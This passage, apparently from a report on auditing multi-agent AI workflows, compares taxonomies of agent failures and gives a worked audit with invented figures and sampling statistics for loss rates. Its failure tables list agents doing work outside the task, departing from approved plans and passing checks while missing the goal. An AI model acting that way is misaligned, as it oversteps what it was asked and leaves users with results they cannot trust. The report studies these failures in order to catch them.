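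Agreement between raters is usually measured with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ measures how much two raters agree beyond chance. If they would agree half the time by chance and actually agree 90% of the time, κ is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Cemri and colleagues report a high κ of 0.88 between human raters, but on only 15 runs. A model that did the labelling reached a κ of 0.77.

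Some of their modes, such as repeating a step, waste effort without changing the goal. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that three of the modes, including loss of the conversation history, require agents that share one process, so they don't arise when each agent has its own context. The newer taxonomy of Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, has 65 types of failure, and 63% of the episodes they collected from GitHub belong to types with no counterpart among the 14. But many of those episodes involve broken tools or services, so the 63% is weak evidence about lost goals.

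Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts for users' complaints about agents that carried out a task in a way the user did not expect, excluding cases where the agent lacked the ability. They found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts and used a model to sort them into 23 categories, a taxonomy they call MANDATE. When checked against human labels, about 95% of the failures the model reported were correct, but it missed about a third of those present.

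| Category in MANDATE | Share of reports | Closest failure mode in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on without making progress | 15.4% | None |
| Ignores an explicit instruction | 13.0% | Requirement dropped, or a fault in execution |
| Departs from the approved plan | 11.5% | Plan condition lost, or a fault in execution |
| Does work outside the task | 7.5% | Assumption added |
| Passes the check but misses the point | 1.9% | Criterion standing in for the goal |
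| Keeps to a plan that events have invalidated | 0.5% | Assumption out of date |

These shares don't show how common each failure is. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 frequent users, and the categories these users had experienced most often were not the ones that appeared most often on Reddit (the rank correlation was 0.03). Users can report only the failures they notice, and those surveyed expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. No category covers properties of the whole or conflicts between subgoals, perhaps because users rarely see the split.

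The survey suggests that auditors may learn of more failures by showing people examples than by asking them to recall one. When Mittal and colleagues asked participants to recall a failure, only 36 of the 73 described a specific one, and together they covered 14 categories. But each of the 23 concrete scenarios that participants read matched something at least one of them had experienced. Similarly, a finance director who has no complaints about last year's review might remember several problems after reading a list of examples.

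Ritchie and colleagues look for the cause in the agent. They distinguish four capabilities: forming the right immediate goal, building an accurate picture of the situation, keeping to higher-level goals during detailed work, and checking that the result is right. A failure in any of the four could lead to a dropped requirement, so their account adds possible causes to the catalogue, which only identifies where the loss occurs. Because their account describes a single agent, it does not cover requirements without an owner.

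| | What it sorts | Evidence | Agreement between people (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | 14 ways in which a team's run goes wrong | 1,642 runs | 0.88, on 15 runs |
| Mittal and colleagues | 23 kinds of conduct that users did not expect | 6,623 reports | 0.71, on 95 posts |
| Li, Bahsoon and Chen | 65 types of failure in agent software | 1,196 episodes from GitHub and 397 from research papers | 0.61 to 0.79, on 230 cases |
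| Ritchie and colleagues | 4 capabilities | 103 pairs of runs | None reported |

The catalogue of twelve has not been tested in this way, and two auditors might well disagree about whether a particular loss was an alteration or an added assumption.

### Training an agent to keep to the goal

Ritchie and colleagues also tested whether training can strengthen the four capabilities. They trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and the like. The model first imitated 3,000 successful runs by another model, then practised the tasks for a reward equal to the share of criteria it met. On 40 office tasks kept out of training, its score rose from 10.0% to 27.5%. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairs to real programs, also rose, from 20.5% to 26.3%, although none of the training tasks involved software engineering.

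Some of the change in behaviour is easy to measure. The trained model ran a formal test in 73.3% of its programming runs, up from 37.5%, and spent less time rereading what it had already seen. But Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that they had no clean aggregate measure of goal stability, their term for keeping to higher-level goals, and their evidence for it comes from individual cases. One case was a study plan in which every course had to be at second-year level. The untrained model noted that a statistics course broke this rule but then added it while repairing an overloaded semester, whereas the trained model kept to the rule.

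The cases came only from tasks that the untrained model failed and the trained model passed. SWE-Bench Pro had 77 of these, but the net gain was 5.8 points on 731 tasks, or about 42 tasks, so the trained model must have failed about 35 that the untrained model passed. Nobody examined whether it lost sight of a higher goal on those tasks. The results also come from a single training run, and the model may simply have learned to explore and test more.

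Goal stability is hard to measure because the researcher has to know which requirements an agent should keep to. A researcher who writes those requirements into the task beforehand can count how many the agent still keeps to.

### An audit of the subscription review

The audit below has three stages, and all its figures are invented. In the first stage, before any executor starts, the auditor compares the original eight-step split with R1 to R10.

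| Finding | Requirements | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| No part serves the requirement | R8, R9, R10 | Empty rows in the trace matrix |
| An instruction changes its meaning | R5 | Source and instruction side by side |
| Nobody answers for the total | R3 | Asking for an owner |
| Every part could succeed without meeting it | R1, R4, R6 | Search for a counterexample |
| Nothing wrong | R2, R7 | |

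The matrix alone would reveal three of the eight problems. The orchestrator repairs all eight, and the auditor then tests whether the repaired split passes requirements on.

For this second stage, the auditor writes a request for an imaginary company and plants 20 requirements in it. One might be "keep every tool that the Lisbon office uses until it closes in March", and another "count a tool as underused if it has fewer than 12 users". Good planted requirements are hard to guess, include a detail that someone could get wrong, and visibly affect the result. Each should appear in only one place. Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from 126 medical notes and failed in 55, mostly because the fact remained in another form or the note no longer read naturally.

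The auditor counts the 20 requirements after each step.

| After this step | Intact | Altered | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Recording the requirements | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Writing the executors' instructions | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Carrying out the parts | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Combining the results | 12 | 3 | 5 |

Only 12 of the 20 requirements (60%) survived intact. An auditor who counted every requirement still present in some form would report 15. Four of the eight losses happened when the orchestrator wrote the instructions, so that is the first step to repair. The one loss that happened while the parts were being carried out was the executor's mistake, because that executor had received the requirement intact.

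With only 20 requirements, the 95% confidence interval for the survival rate runs from 36% to 81%, and it would be wider if the orchestrator tends to lose several requirements together. Repeating the test with new requirements would narrow the interval. The auditor should also run the request once without the planted requirements. If the agents keep the Lisbon tools without being told to, finding them in the first result doesn't show that anyone relayed the instruction.

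This tests only stated requirements. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) offers a way to test unstated ones. Each of its 64 tasks has five true requirements. In 39% of the tasks, the first instruction deliberately covers none of them; in 50% it covers one, and in 11% it covers two. An auditor could similarly leave the rule about the Lisbon office out of the request and put it in an email that a careful orchestrator would read.

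### How many clean reviews are enough?

The third stage estimates how often the split loses part of the goal in real use. Suppose a consulting firm uses the same split to review subscriptions for many client companies. It picks finished reviews at random, and an expert compares each one with everything the client wanted. If the split loses part of the goal in a share *p* of all reviews, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all free of losses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest loss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

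p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives the same formula for the risk of side effects that no patient in a trial has shown.

| Reviews, all without a loss | Loss rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Manufacturers use the same calculation, and the trade publication Quality Digest also gives 59 faultless samples as enough for 95% confidence that at least 95% of a process's output is sound. When no losses are found, the upper limit on the loss rate is roughly 3/n, or 5.1% for 59 reviews. If the expert finds one loss among the 59, the limit rises to 7.8%. To stay at 5% with one loss allowed, the firm would have needed to plan for 93 reviews from the start, because adding reviews until the figure looks good would make the confidence level meaningless.

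The calculation assumes that the firm samples at random and that the reviewer can recognise a loss. Choosing the reviews that are easiest to check, or changing the split halfway through, breaks the first assumption. The second assumption is harder to satisfy. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the search was before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-written messages to patients. If the firm's expert recognises 30% of losses, the firm can conclude from 59 clean reviews only that the loss rate is below about 16.5%. It would need 199 clean reviews to conclude that the rate is below 5%. The firm can estimate the expert's detection rate by mixing in some reviews with planted losses.

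A company that reviews its own subscriptions once a year will never have 59 reviews to sample, but it could follow 59 of its 200 subscriptions from payment to recommendation. If all 59 are right, the company can be 95% confident that no more than eight of the 200 are wrong. This doesn't check the budget total, and eight errors may be too many if one affects the subscription that holds the tax records.

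### With time for only three checks

The most useful check is for the person who set the task to follow a few items from the raw sources to the final result. In the subscription review, the finance director could start from ten payments in the bank and card statements. This end-to-end test should come first because it doesn't depend on anyone's list of requirements. It can reveal expectations nobody wrote down, requirements that were altered, and faults between parts.

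Second, someone other than the orchestrator should check the recorded requirements one at a time, first against the instructions and later against the assembled result. This takes little effort, targets the kind of loss for which there is the most direct evidence, and avoids the open question that AI judges answered poorly. For each requirement, the checker should confirm that it is there, compare the details, and ask who is responsible for it.

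The third check is to look for an outcome in which every part succeeds but the goal fails. In the subscription review, this check revealed three problems that were marked as covered in the matrix. It comes last because it takes more skill and is supported only by worked examples, not by any measurement of how many failures it prevents.

These three checks leave out backbriefs, which miss any mistake that the orchestrator and executor share, and extra judges for each part, who often make the same errors. If the task could do permanent damage, the search for a counterexample should come first, because following ten payments afterwards won't bring back deleted records. Someone who plans to reuse the split many times could replace that search with planted requirements, since the same 20 can test every later version.
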